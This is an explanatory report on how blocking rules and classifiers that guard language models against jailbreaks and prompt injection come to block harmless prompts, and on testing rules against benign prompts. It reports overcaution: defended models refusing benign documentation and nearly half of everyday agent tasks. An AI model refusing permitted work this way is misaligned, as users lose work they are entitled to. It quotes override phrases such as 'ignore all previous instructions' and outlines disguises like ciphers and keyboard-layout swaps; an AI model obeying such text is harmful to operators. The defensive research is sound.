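# Over-broad safety rules: testing them on benign prompts and sending uncertain inputs to slower classifiers

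## What blocking rules do and how their mistakes are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes a reply to the text a user sends it, called the prompt. Providers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with stealing passwords. A jailbreak is a wording that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In a related attack, prompt injection, text in the prompt or in a document the model reads overrides the instructions of whoever runs the service. Providers defend against both attacks partly with software outside the model. The simplest such software is a blocking rule, which stops any prompt that meets a fixed condition, such as matching a text pattern.

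A blocking rule can match benign prompts, which are harmless requests of the kind the service exists to answer, as well as attacks. A rule is over-broad if it matches a material share of benign prompts. Hard benign prompts, which share words or structure with attacks, are the most likely to match. Examples include a student's question about how jailbreaks work and a security engineer's request for help with a suspicious e-mail.

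### Where a rule sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, uses "guardrail" for any mechanism that monitors traffic to and from a model. Some guardrails check the prompt before it reaches the model, some examine the model's internal computation while it runs, and some check the reply before the user sees it. When a guardrail blocks, the user gets a stock sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". A blocking rule acts on the prompt before the model processes it.

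A trained classifier can be used in the same place as a rule. It is a model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, trained on labelled examples of attacks and benign prompts. It typically gives each prompt a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. A rule only determines whether the prompt matches. Wang and colleagues say that classifiers catch more complex patterns than rules and cope better with new attacks, but require training data and computing power.

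A model's own refusals are separate from outside monitoring. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes safeguards for models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and also runs automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. Every user has to get past both layers, but the consequences of being wrongly suspected differ between them. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, that a user can sometimes recover from a model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas a block at the gateway is final for that input because the model never receives it.

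### Why providers still write rules

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains why Cisco, the networking and security company, still writes patterns by hand even though classifiers generalise better. Cisco's rules, called signatures, use YARA, a tool that malware analysts built to recognise malicious files. A YARA rule combines pieces of text and regular expressions (patterns that describe a whole family of strings) with logical conditions. For example, a rule might match only when a prompt contains one phrase and either of two others. Such rules suit attacks that people copy from a template.

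Blocking rules are useful mainly because they can be added quickly. Retraining a classifier on a new attack is slow and expensive, and Cisco then releases the retrained classifier in stages over several days to weeks, because retraining may also make it block inputs that it used to pass. Adding a rule doesn't change the classifiers. A rule also gives the same result on the same text every time, so engineers can run it over stored prompts to see which outcomes would change. Swanda and colleagues also use signatures to correct a classifier's systematic false alarms until the next model is ready.

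Rules are also cheap, because matching text against a list of patterns doesn't require a model. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests for attacks, estimates the cost of running a model on every request instead. At ten million requests a day, it would be about \$93,000 a year for Jev and \$614,000 for Clef, two of the models tested. These figures are for short requests (benign ones were at most 1,000 characters), and the cost rises with length, so prompts with whole documents pasted into them would cost a good deal more.

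Finally, people can read blocking rules. When a customer complains about a block, an engineer can find the rule that matched, see which words triggered it and edit the rule. A neural classifier gives the engineer a score, and the engineer has to guess the reason for it.

Blocking rules don't take meaning into account. A hypothetical rule that blocks every prompt containing "ignore previous instructions" would stop a journalist who asks why chatbots fall for "ignore previous instructions", but it would miss an attacker who writes "forget what they told you earlier". Shire and Kim measured both kinds of failure in a set of patterns they wrote to catch phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the operator's hidden instructions, role-play triggers and signs of encoded text. On an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks, the patterns flagged only 3.5% of the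 attacks and no benign prompts. On 1,472 hard benign prompts, they flagged 337, or 22.9%.

Neither number is a forecast of how blocking rules would perform in deployment. Shire and Kim meant these rules as a minimal baseline, and a team that writes a rule against one known attack should catch far more of that attack. They also chose the hard benign prompts to provoke errors, so the error rate on live traffic would be lower. However, the same patterns made no errors on ordinary benign text, so testing on that text alone would not have revealed the problem.

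### Counting the mistakes

Four measures of a rule's performance are easy to confuse because each is a fraction of a different group of prompts. A rule flags a prompt when the prompt matches it.

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the rule flags.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of benign prompts that the rule flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.
- **Base rate** is the share of all prompts that are attacks.

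As an invented example, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. A rule has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Attacks | Benign prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Passed | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of about 1,090, or roughly 8%. Eleven of every twelve prompts the rule blocks are harmless, even though it catches nine attacks in ten and leaves 99.9% of benign prompts alone. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a rule that never matched anything would be right about 99.99% of these prompts, a higher share than the real rule gets right.

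The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use in the same form, is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the first product is 0.00009 and the second is about 0.001, so false alarms outnumber caught attacks by about 11 to 1. Raising recall until the rule caught all 100 attacks would only increase precision from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would increase it to 47%.

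Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a small site that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. A detector that flags all twenty of those records still needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the rate of the invented rule above, about 2% are real. Axelsson also noted that making a pattern more general, so that it catches more variations, immediately raises the risk of false alarms.

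The base rate is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. One of its hypothetical defences stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 0.1% of harmless interactions, like the rule above. But at a base rate of 0.1%, ten times that of the rule above, its precision is 47%, about six times as high. If the 100 daily attacks in the example fall to 10, the rule still blocks about 1,000 benign prompts a day, and its precision drops below 1%.

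Published test results rarely show this, because test sets contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check whether an agent, an LLM that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, has been hijacked. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One detector they tested themselves would score a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time. But when attacks were 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Shire and Kim found that detectors that read prompts also lose precision when attacks are rarer. The precision of their best one falls from 89% with nine benign prompts per attack to 7% with 999.

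A precision figure means little without the base rate. Recall and false-positive rate are better to measure in advance because they don't depend on the base rate, though they vary with the attacks and benign prompts included in the test.

### What a false positive costs

False positives most obviously harm people who ask a reasonable question and get a refusal. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 50 prompts a working day would be wrongly refused about once a month, which most people would tolerate. But false positives are not spread evenly across users. Suppose (invented numbers again) that 1% of all prompts touch on security and that the rule wrongly blocks a tenth of those and nothing else. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but a security analyst would have a tenth of their security prompts blocked. OpenAI warns that its own safeguards may affect developers and security professionals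 while it calibrates its policies and classifiers.

Much of the traffic to a model comes from programs, such as one that summarises every incoming support ticket. When a request is wrongly blocked, the program has no way to detect that a different phrasing would have gone through. It usually sends the same template each time, so a rule that matches the template blocks every request. Swanda and colleagues treat such false positives as the main danger in updating a defence. They write that security vendors have repeatedly released updates by accident that produced catastrophic numbers of false positives and broke their customers' critical infrastructure.

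*Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that frequent false alarms can also lead people to disable or ignore a detection system. Axelsson expected that the lone security officer in his example would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to investigate them all. He adds that burglars have long known to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when the guards are used to false ones. A blocking rule acts without a guard, so the pressure to switch it off comes from customers and the colleagues who answer their complaints. That pressure can get useful rules switched off along with the bad one.

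How much of this a provider should accept depends on the drawbacks of an intervention and the harm it prevents, as *Evaluating Deception* notes. A precision of 8% could be defensible for a rule against an attack that extracts instructions for a weapon, but not for a rule that stops people from making a chatbot swear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of trained classifiers at Anthropic that flags 0.05% of production traffic. Its predecessor had a refusal rate of 0.38%, which, according to the paper, limited how far the company could deploy it. The single invented rule above would block twice as much traffic as the whole newer system flags.

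The other way to change the balance is to make the intervention less harmful when it is mistaken. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending requests that automated detection may have mistaken for misuse to an older model, GPT-5.2, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one. Another option is escalation, which means sending an input to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of deciding at once. If a match leads only to escalation, the roughly 1,000 benign prompts in the example take some extra computing time and are briefly delayed, and most of their senders need never notice.

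### From a new attack to a working rule

In a layered defence, rules and fast classifiers check all traffic, a slower classifier checks only the inputs they escalate, and the model's own training is a further barrier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys current practice, describes how OpenAI uses this arrangement against biological misuse. A fast classifier picks out replies on sensitive topics, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see them. Hand-written rules can also respond to attacks that are only days old, which trained components cannot do.

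To write a rule, an analyst takes such an attack and looks for a pattern that its copies share. Before the rule may block live traffic, it should pass a false-positive gate, which is a test on benign prompts. Cisco, for instance, scans its stored prompts with each new signature. Even if each rule passes on its own, users experience the pooled false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts that at least one rule in the set flags. The provider also has to decide whether a match should block the prompt or escalate it. The rule can first run in shadow mode, which records its matches on live traffic without acting on them. Once the rule is active, somebody has to keep reviewing its matches, narrow it when it catches legitimate users, and delete it when a retrained classifier makes it unnecessary.

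## How a rule written for one attack comes to block harmless prompts

A rule against a new attack is least likely to block harmless prompts when it matches only the exact text that copies of the attack share. But attackers reword their prompts, so the analyst soon has to widen the rule. The analyst sees the attacks that got through, but won't see the harmless prompts that a wider rule would block unless somebody looks for them.

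### Why a wider rule never has fewer false positives

Most blocking rules match a prompt only if it meets several conditions at once. Even a rule that looks for a fixed phrase requires all the words to be present, in the right order, with nothing between them. An analyst can widen such a rule either by dropping a condition or by adding an alternative to one, so that "contains 'ignore'" becomes "contains 'ignore' or 'override'".

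Either way, the new rule matches every prompt that the old one matched, including the benign ones. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall, so the best outcome is that recall rises while the false-positive rate stays the same.

This argument doesn't cover every edit. Many rules have exceptions, such as "unless the prompt mentions git", and adding an alternative to an exception makes the rule match fewer prompts. An analyst can also replace one condition with another, so the new rule may not match everything the old one did. Only an edit that removes some matches and adds others can both raise recall and lower the false-positive rate. For that, the new conditions must separate attacks from harmless prompts better than the old ones did.

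Precision can move in either direction when a rule gets wider:

precision of the wider rule = w × precision of the old rule + (1 − w) × share of attacks among the newly matched prompts

Here w is the share of the wider rule's matches that the old rule already caught. Precision falls whenever attacks are rarer among the new matches than among the old ones. They usually are, because the first version of a rule contains the wording most specific to the attack.

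The argument also applies to a classifier with a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more prompts in addition to those it already flagged, just as dropping a condition does for a rule.

### Widening one rule in three steps

Suppose the new attack contains the phrase "ignore all previous instructions". The table shows a rule against it and two broader versions. The counts are invented and assume a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, 100 of them attacks.

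| The rule stops a prompt that contains | A harmless prompt that it newly stops | Attacks stopped per day | Benign prompts stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" | "Translate 'ignore all previous instructions' into French." | 40 | 5 |
| "ignore" or "override", and also "previous instructions" | "Does step 7 override the previous instructions about the fuse?" | 60 | 50 |
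| "ignore" or "override" | "How do I make git diff ignore whitespace?" | 75 | 4,050 |

A rule that matches an attack's exact phrase catches few harmless prompts. Most of them come from people quoting the attack, such as teachers, journalists and security staff, and an analyst could have guessed this.

The next version no longer requires the words to be adjacent and accepts a second verb, so it now catches "Override your previous instructions". It also catches prompts unrelated to AI security, from people following a manual, recipe or contract in which a later line changes an earlier one.

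The last version drops "previous instructions" altogether. It catches "Ignore what they told you earlier" but still misses attackers who write "forget" instead. It also catches a good deal of ordinary technical writing, such as documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file or how to override a default timeout. Java programmers mark methods with "@Override", which matches if the pattern is case-insensitive. If the pattern also matches parts of words, it blocks any prompt that mentions ".gitignore", a file that many software projects contain.

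Precision in the example falls from 89% to 55% and then to 1.8% as the rule widens, but even the last figure understates how bad the final step is. That step stops 15 more attacks and 4,000 more benign prompts, or about 267 benign prompts for each extra attack. The average for the whole rule is only 54 because it includes the attacks that narrower versions caught while blocking few benign prompts. An analyst deciding whether to widen a rule again should look at how many more attacks and benign prompts that step would stop.

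### Trained defences react to the same words

Even trained defences, which can in principle use the whole prompt, often refuse harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tests two ways of training a language model to resist prompt injection. StruQ trains the model on prompts that keep instructions and data in separately marked fields. SecAlign trains it on pairs of replies, one desirable and one undesirable. With both methods, the refusals come from the protected model, not from a filter in front of it.

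The benign test consisted of 61 pieces of technical documentation that used words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass" legitimately. Thirty covered general topics, such as compiler options, and 31 covered security. After StruQ training, Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in effect behaved like the widest rule in the table, refusing 21 of the 30 general samples (70%) and 22 of the 31 security samples (71%). The refused samples included a passage on ignoring whitespace in git diff and one on setting a longer timeout.

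SecAlign produced a different pattern. Llama 3 trained with it refused only 1 of the 30 general samples (3.3%) but 14 of the 31 security samples (45%). Mistral, another open model, refused 2 of 30 (6.7%) and 20 of 31 (65%). These models accepted the passage about the timeout but refused one about bypassing certificate validation in a development environment. Li and Zhao infer that SecAlign taught the models to react to a trigger word combined with security vocabulary. This rule has one more condition than StruQ's, so it matches fewer harmless prompts, and those it still matches come from people who work in security.

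There are few samples, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two topics. The 95% interval is about 29% to 62% for the 14 of 31, and about 1% to 17% for the 1 of 30. The absolute rates are less meaningful because Li and Zhao chose the samples to expose failures, which they describe as prompts that the undefended model answers and the defended one refuses. The undefended models' rate of 0% on this set is therefore unsurprising, and none of the rates can be used to predict how many users would get a refusal in deployment.

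Meta SecAlign, a later version, has a false-positive rate of 0.2% in the same comparison, but this figure must come from prompts other than the 61 samples, since a single refusal among those would already be 1.6%. The paper gives the same rate for a run with 500 benign prompts. How Meta SecAlign would do on the 61 is unknown, so its low rate may not be a counterexample.

Trigger words don't explain every false refusal either. Li and Zhao gave the models 97 everyday agent tasks, such as "Find the quarterly report in the documents folder". SecAlign models refused 46% to 47% of these at the first step, before reading any outside text, while the undefended models refused at most 1%. Because the agent software treats a refusal as a temporary error and tries again, the model often kept refusing until it ran out of steps. Mistral completed half of the tasks without a defence and 1% with SecAlign.

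External filters, which sit where a blocking rule would, have the problem too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. (Li and Zhao are among the authors, so the two studies are not independent.) The team ran the filters on 3,978 ordinary benign prompts and on 113 benign prompts that each contain three words typical of attacks, then removed those words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again.

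| Filter | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, inserting a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%. The closest figure in the paper's results is Lakera Guard's rise of 49.4 percentage points, from 9.1% to 58.5%. But those two rates come from different sets of prompts, and the second set has three trigger words per prompt. The last column is better evidence because only the words change. Removing them lowered Lakera Guard's rate by about 11 points, so most of its rise must have another cause, such as the subject or style of the prompts. The words explain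 much more for ProtectAI, whose rate fell by 30 points. For Deepset, the change amounts to one prompt out of 113.

Models trained with StruQ or SecAlign refused between 0% and 16% of the same trigger-word prompts, while the undefended models refused 3% to 7%. StruQ reached 70% on the 61 documentation samples, so these figures depend strongly on the prompts in the test.

Li and colleagues also found that refusals depended on a question's position in the prompt, a condition no analyst would write into a rule. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. In the data used to train such defences, the injected instruction often comes after a legitimate task, so a position near the end of the prompt predicts an attack fairly well.

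They explain that a model lowers its training error by using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature relates to intent. If "ignore" occurs in most of the attacks and hardly any of the benign examples, the model can label most examples correctly from that word alone. An analyst who writes a rule from a set of attacks, with no benign prompts to compare, is in much the same position.

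### Good test scores and confident errors

Shire and Kim asked whether a better threshold could solve the problem. They trained three detectors on the same data. One is a simple statistical model that weighs single words and pairs of words, and the other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are small neural language models. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. On the ordinary test set, all three scored above 0.96, and DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of the benign prompts.

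Shire and Kim wrote 600 of the benchmark's 1,472 hard benign prompts to resemble attacks. They took the other 872 from public collections of instructions and conversations, filtering for topics such as security and system prompts. At the default threshold, DeBERTa flagged 31% of these 872 prompts, and the other two detectors each flagged 46%.

They then tried the full range of thresholds and kept those that gave an F1 of at least 0.95. At those thresholds, the lowest false-positive rates on the 872 prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT over five training runs each. The word-based model's lowest rate was 24.1%. No single run had a rate as low as 10%, and the lowest was 12.3%.

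A threshold helps only if the wrongly flagged prompts score lower than the attacks, and DeBERTa's mostly did not. In the training run that Shire and Kim examined, 32% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and 63% scored 0.1 or less. The detector scored the wrongly flagged prompts as high as real attacks, so a system that escalates only middling scores would never send them to a slower classifier. Rescaling the scores to calibrate them better doesn't separate these prompts from attacks either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

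This result applies to the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. They also tested ProtectAI's detector as released, and it flagged only 8.3% of the 872 prompts. However, it caught 86% of attacks, and its F1 of 0.90 put it outside the limit. A lower false-positive rate was therefore possible, but with more missed attacks. The same detector flagged 41% of the 600 prompts that Shire and Kim wrote. Li and colleagues tested what appears to be the same version, and it flagged 54% of their trigger-word prompts. A single "false-positive rate on hard prompts" for this detector would be meaningless without a description of the prompts.

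Shire and Kim suggest that the detectors flag harmless prompts because they rely on words and sentence forms that accompany attacks in the training data but also occur in legitimate writing about security. They call this a hypothesis, and they didn't test it directly for the two neural detectors. In the word-based model, whose weights they could read, "disregard", "system", "guidelines" and "hidden" all count strongly towards classifying a prompt as an attack. Of the 872 harmless prompts, 23% contain a word associated with overriding instructions. The word-based model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help with writing a system prompt that would resist attacks.

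Sentence form seems to matter at least as much as vocabulary. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that had an instruction-like construction, such as "act as a", and 25% of the rest. The difference persisted among prompts from a single collection. In a separate test, adding a prefix that resembled a system prompt to hard benign prompts raised DeBERTa's false-positive rate to 92%. An application that adds a standard preamble to each request could trigger these false positives even if its users' requests stay the same.

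Shire and Kim also retrained the neural detectors with 419 benign prompts they had written using security language, the nearest equivalent to adding exceptions to a rule. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts they had written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 public prompts. Training with fewer of the new examples gave about the same result. The retraining helped only with prompts that resembled the new examples, just as an exception for "git diff" doesn't help someone asking about timeouts. Training examples closer to the public prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try them.

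### The case for a broad rule

Narrow rules are still unsafe. A rule that matches one exact phrase fails as soon as an attacker changes a word, alternates capitals, inserts symbols between letters or encodes the request. A provider that counts only false positives would end up with rules that stop only old attacks.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) gives an example of how small a gap can be. The paper describes a small classifier of the same name for Russian and English prompts. One disguise used in its tests is Russian text typed with an English keyboard layout, so that each letter comes out as the English-layout character on the same key. An early version of the classifier missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form, although its training data included the disguise. Six letters were converted differently in the training data and the test data. After the developers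 made the two conversions match and rebalanced the disguised examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The versions also differ in other ways, so the six letters may not account for all of the improvement.

But the wider coverage produces many false positives. People also type harmless questions with the wrong keyboard layout by accident, and the released classifier flags 26% of benign requests in this form, compared with 5.3% of the same requests in normal spelling. Even writing them entirely in capitals raises the rate to 17%. The developers made these benign requests difficult on purpose by pairing them with harmful ones on the same subjects. On the full set of 4,234 undisguised benign requests, the rate is 1.6%.

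Oblakov and colleagues tried to catch more disguised attacks while blocking fewer disguised benign requests. Over six rounds of added training data and one change to the training objective, improving one repeatedly made the other worse, and none of the data mixtures they tried removed the trade-off. Every version had about 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether a larger model would have avoided it. The developers also used their own tests, and this part of them is entirely in Russian.

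Oblakov and colleagues had more success with this trade-off in one earlier round. They replaced the mix of training sources and paired examples, and the share of benign English prompts that the classifier flagged dropped from 59% to 15%. Moving the threshold in the same round didn't help. The comparison was a development check, not a controlled experiment, but it fits the argument about conjunctions. Moving the threshold only changes the cutoff in a fixed ranking of prompts, but new training data can change the ranking, just as a new condition can change which prompts a rule matches.

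The equivalent for a hand-written rule is to widen one condition and tighten another. To catch more verbs than "ignore", an analyst can add "override" and "disregard" while requiring the object to be the model's own instructions, as in "your instructions" or "your system prompt". The rule then catches rewordings that the exact phrase missed and lets through the questions about whitespace and timeouts. It still blocks a user who asks how to protect a chatbot against "disregard your system prompt", because the question contains the attack phrase.

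The analyst can also leave the original rule unchanged and write a separate narrow rule for each new variant, which keeps each rule easy to read and delete. But because any one of these rules can block a prompt, together they act as a single rule with many alternatives. Each new rule therefore either raises the combined false-positive rate or leaves it unchanged, just as widening the original rule would.

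## Testing each rule on benign prompts before it can block

Before a new rule affects any user, a false-positive gate shows which harmless prompts the rule would block. The provider runs the draft rule on stored attacks and stored benign prompts, then compares the results with preset limits.

### The procedure

An analyst or a language model drafts a rule from the attacks observed so far. A program then checks that the rule is valid and runs quickly. Some regular expressions take an extremely long time on certain inputs, a fault known as catastrophic backtracking, and a rule with this fault could hold up the whole service.

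The program then runs the rule on the observed attacks and on variants of them written by people or a model. This test comes before the benign one because a rule that matches nothing, for example due to a typo, would pass the benign test with no false positives.

Finally, the program runs the rule on the benign prompts. If the rule stays within the limit for every group of users, it may block prompts. Otherwise the analyst narrows it and repeats all the tests, since a narrower rule may miss attacks that the previous version caught. If several attempts fail, the provider either rejects the rule or lets it escalate prompts but not block them. The limit for escalation can be higher, because a benign prompt that matches only has to wait for a slower classifier.

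```
repeat up to 5 times:
    if the rule is invalid or too slow:
        problem = the error
    else if it misses an observed attack or too many variants:
        problem = the attacks it missed
    else:
        hits = the benign prompts it matches, by group
        if every group is within its blocking limit:
            ACCEPT the rule for blocking and stop
        if every group is within its escalation limit:
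            spare = this version of the rule
        problem = hits, and the attacks it caught
    rule = revise(rule, problem)

if there is a spare: ACCEPT it for escalation only
otherwise: REJECT
```

Whoever revises an over-broad rule needs both the benign prompts it matched and the attacks it caught. The benign prompts show what to exclude, but not which conditions the rule has to keep.

### An early version with rules written by a model

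In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) described an early gate of this kind for prompts. They assumed that no defence stops every jailbreak, so providers should learn to block new ones quickly after seeing a few examples. They compared five ways of doing this, one of which used regular expressions (regexes).

Their benchmark contained six jailbreak strategies. One hid the harmful request in an unfinished Python script or table, and another wrote it in a cipher. For each strategy, a language model generated 1,000 imitations of the observed examples, aimed at other harmful goals. This gave 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts, depending on which model the filter was protecting. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to write a regex for each attack prompt.

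A program checked that each regex compiled, ran without getting stuck, matched the attack prompt it was meant for, and matched nothing in a fixed set of benign prompts. If a check failed, the program sent Claude the reason. For a false positive, it included a benign prompt that the regex had matched and an instruction to write a narrower version. Claude had up to five attempts per attack prompt. Peng and colleagues kept every regex that passed, and their filter blocked any prompt that matched at least one of these regexes.

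After one example of each strategy, the regexes reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies for different harmful goals more than fifteenfold, averaged over three protected models. They also reduced the success of variants they had not been written for, but their performance dropped much more than that of the best method, a fine-tuned classifier, which still achieved a more than fifteenfold reduction. One variant suggests why patterns struggle. The cipher examples that the defences could learn from used shifted letters or number codes, but the unseen variant used Morse code, and a pattern that looks for rows of numbers can't match dots and dashes.

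Generating 1,000 imitations per strategy instead of none cut the success rate of attacks against the regexes by only about half, counting familiar and unseen variants together. The same change cut the success rate against the classifier from 12% to about 1.3%. A classifier can learn what the imitations have in common, whereas each regex only had to match one prompt.

Peng and colleagues measured how often ordinary users' prompts were refused, using WildChat, a public collection of prompts that people sent to ChatGPT. All five methods raised the refusal rate. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable but show the rates only in charts, so it can't be compared exactly with the fifteenfold reduction. The regexes in the final filter had matched nothing in the benign set used to check them, so any refusals they added must have come from prompts outside that set. Peng and colleagues do not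 explain how they divided WildChat between checking the regexes and measuring refusals.

WildChat may also be an easier test than live traffic because it has fewer hard benign prompts. Automated moderation tools filtered it for inappropriate content and probably removed some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects too.

The generated attacks also had faults. In one example from the appendix, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for bomb instructions, but it wrote a prompt asking for a device to warn a community of an emergency. The prompt still contained the jailbreak's wording, which a regex could reasonably target. But the program would also have accepted a regex that matched the sentences about emergency planning, as long as it matched nothing in the benign set. A provider that generates variants should check that they are attacks before writing rules against them.

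### Cisco's signatures

In Cisco's process, which Swanda and colleagues published a year later, people write the rules. A program looks for patterns in new attacks that might suit YARA, and a language model drafts a report on each attack. Analysts correct the report, look for likely false positives and consider how a rule might disrupt customers' work. They then write a signature specific enough to avoid matching most harmless text.

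Cisco tests the signature on a growing store of prompts. The store includes customers' prompts that Cisco has permission to keep, public datasets, prompts generated by its staff, and translations into various languages. Customers' prompts are especially useful because they are real inputs to the product, which public collections of chatbot conversations can only approximate.

The test compares the complete current package of signatures with one that includes the new rule. Engineers inspect only the prompts whose outcome differs, so they see what the new rule would add without reading prompts that another signature already catches. In a second test, Cisco runs a large set of prompts through the full system, including the classifiers. Because the classifiers haven't changed, the test can reuse their stored scores, so it is fast enough and takes little enough compute to repeat for every update.

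A signature must also meet limits on running time and computing resources. Swanda and colleagues don't publish their false-positive limits or the false-positive rates their signatures achieve. Their paper usefully describes how a company organises a gate, but it doesn't show how well the gate works.

### Repairing and selecting rules

Measurements of this kind of gate are available from two 2026 security systems. Neither system filters prompts, so their error rates don't apply to prompt filters, but their methods for repairing and selecting rules could.

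*RuleAutopilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic and raises alerts. The system starts from a recording of a piece of malware's traffic. Each rule has to load in Suricata, raise an alert on the recording it came from and raise none on recordings of harmless programs.

A separate repair agent revises the rules that fail, whereas in Rapid Response the model that wrote a regex also revised it. When a rule fires on harmless traffic, the repair agent receives the harmless connections that triggered it and the malware connections that it correctly matched. A model that sees only one false positive may just add an exception for that case. After three failed repairs, the system discards the rule.

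Some rules fire only when a computer makes many connections within a short time. The designers also kept the automatic repairs from removing this condition, because removing it would make the rules fire more easily but defeat their purpose.

Ur Rehman and colleagues switched on the checks one at a time for 1,296 malware recordings. The middle column below shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the alerts matched those from expert-written rules.

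| Checks in use | Agreement with expert rules | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Rule loads | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Rule loads and fires on the malware | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| All three, including the benign check | 0.539 | 0.006% |

The false-positive rate rose once the system required rules to fire on the malware, probably because some rules that had never fired on anything now did. The benign check then cut the rate to about a twentieth of that level without worsening detection. On a smaller set of 100 recordings, the rate before the benign check was much higher, at 2.09%, and the check reduced it to 0.05%.

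These figures must be averages over the small sets of rules written for individual recordings, because the researchers had only 981 benign recordings, and a false alarm on one of them would already make the rate 0.1%. They therefore don't show how often all the rules together would fire on harmless traffic.

The agent attempted 247 repairs across all types of fault, and 124 of them worked. If a gate had no way to reject rules, engineers would be under pressure to let through the ones whose repairs failed.

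Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, discarded faulty rules instead of repairing them. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from Google, read reports of what 4,307 malicious Windows programs did when they ran in an isolated environment, and wrote 13,998 detection rules. The researchers kept a rule only if it met all five of these conditions:

- It compiled.
- It matched the malicious program it was written from.
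- It matched none of 7,006 benign programs.
- It produced errors on fewer than 10% of the files.
- It finished running within five minutes.

This left 8,648 rules, or 62%. The other 5,350 were not all too broad, since some simply failed to compile or run properly.

Discarding over-broad rules makes sense when a model can easily write thousands of rules and many cover the same behaviour. A provider facing a new jailbreak may have only two or three candidate rules and no other protection, so repairing an over-broad rule is more useful than discarding it.

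None of the 8,648 rules matched a benign program in the first month of data, but together they flagged an average of 1.6% of benign programs in later months. Saul and colleagues eliminated most of these false positives without deleting any rules. They grouped similar rules into clusters and classified a program as malware outright only if it matched more than six clusters. If it matched between one and six, Gemini classified it using the report. The false-positive rate fell to 0.24%, while recall fell only from 94.2% to 93.6%.

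### Why asking the model is not enough

An over-broad rule can get through if a provider skips the benign test and only asks the model that writes the rule whether it would match anything harmless. In an example from Saul and colleagues, Gemini classified a harmless program as malware partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had Gemini turn this reason into a rule and ran it on the 7,006 benign programs. It matched 158 of them, or 2.3%.

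Gemini's reasoning was plausible, since few harmless programs change these settings. But a blocking rule requires a measurement of how often harmless programs do so, which a single report can't provide. Similarly, a model asked about prompts may well have learned that programmers use the word "override", but it has no data on how many of a provider's customers are programmers or what they paste into their prompts.

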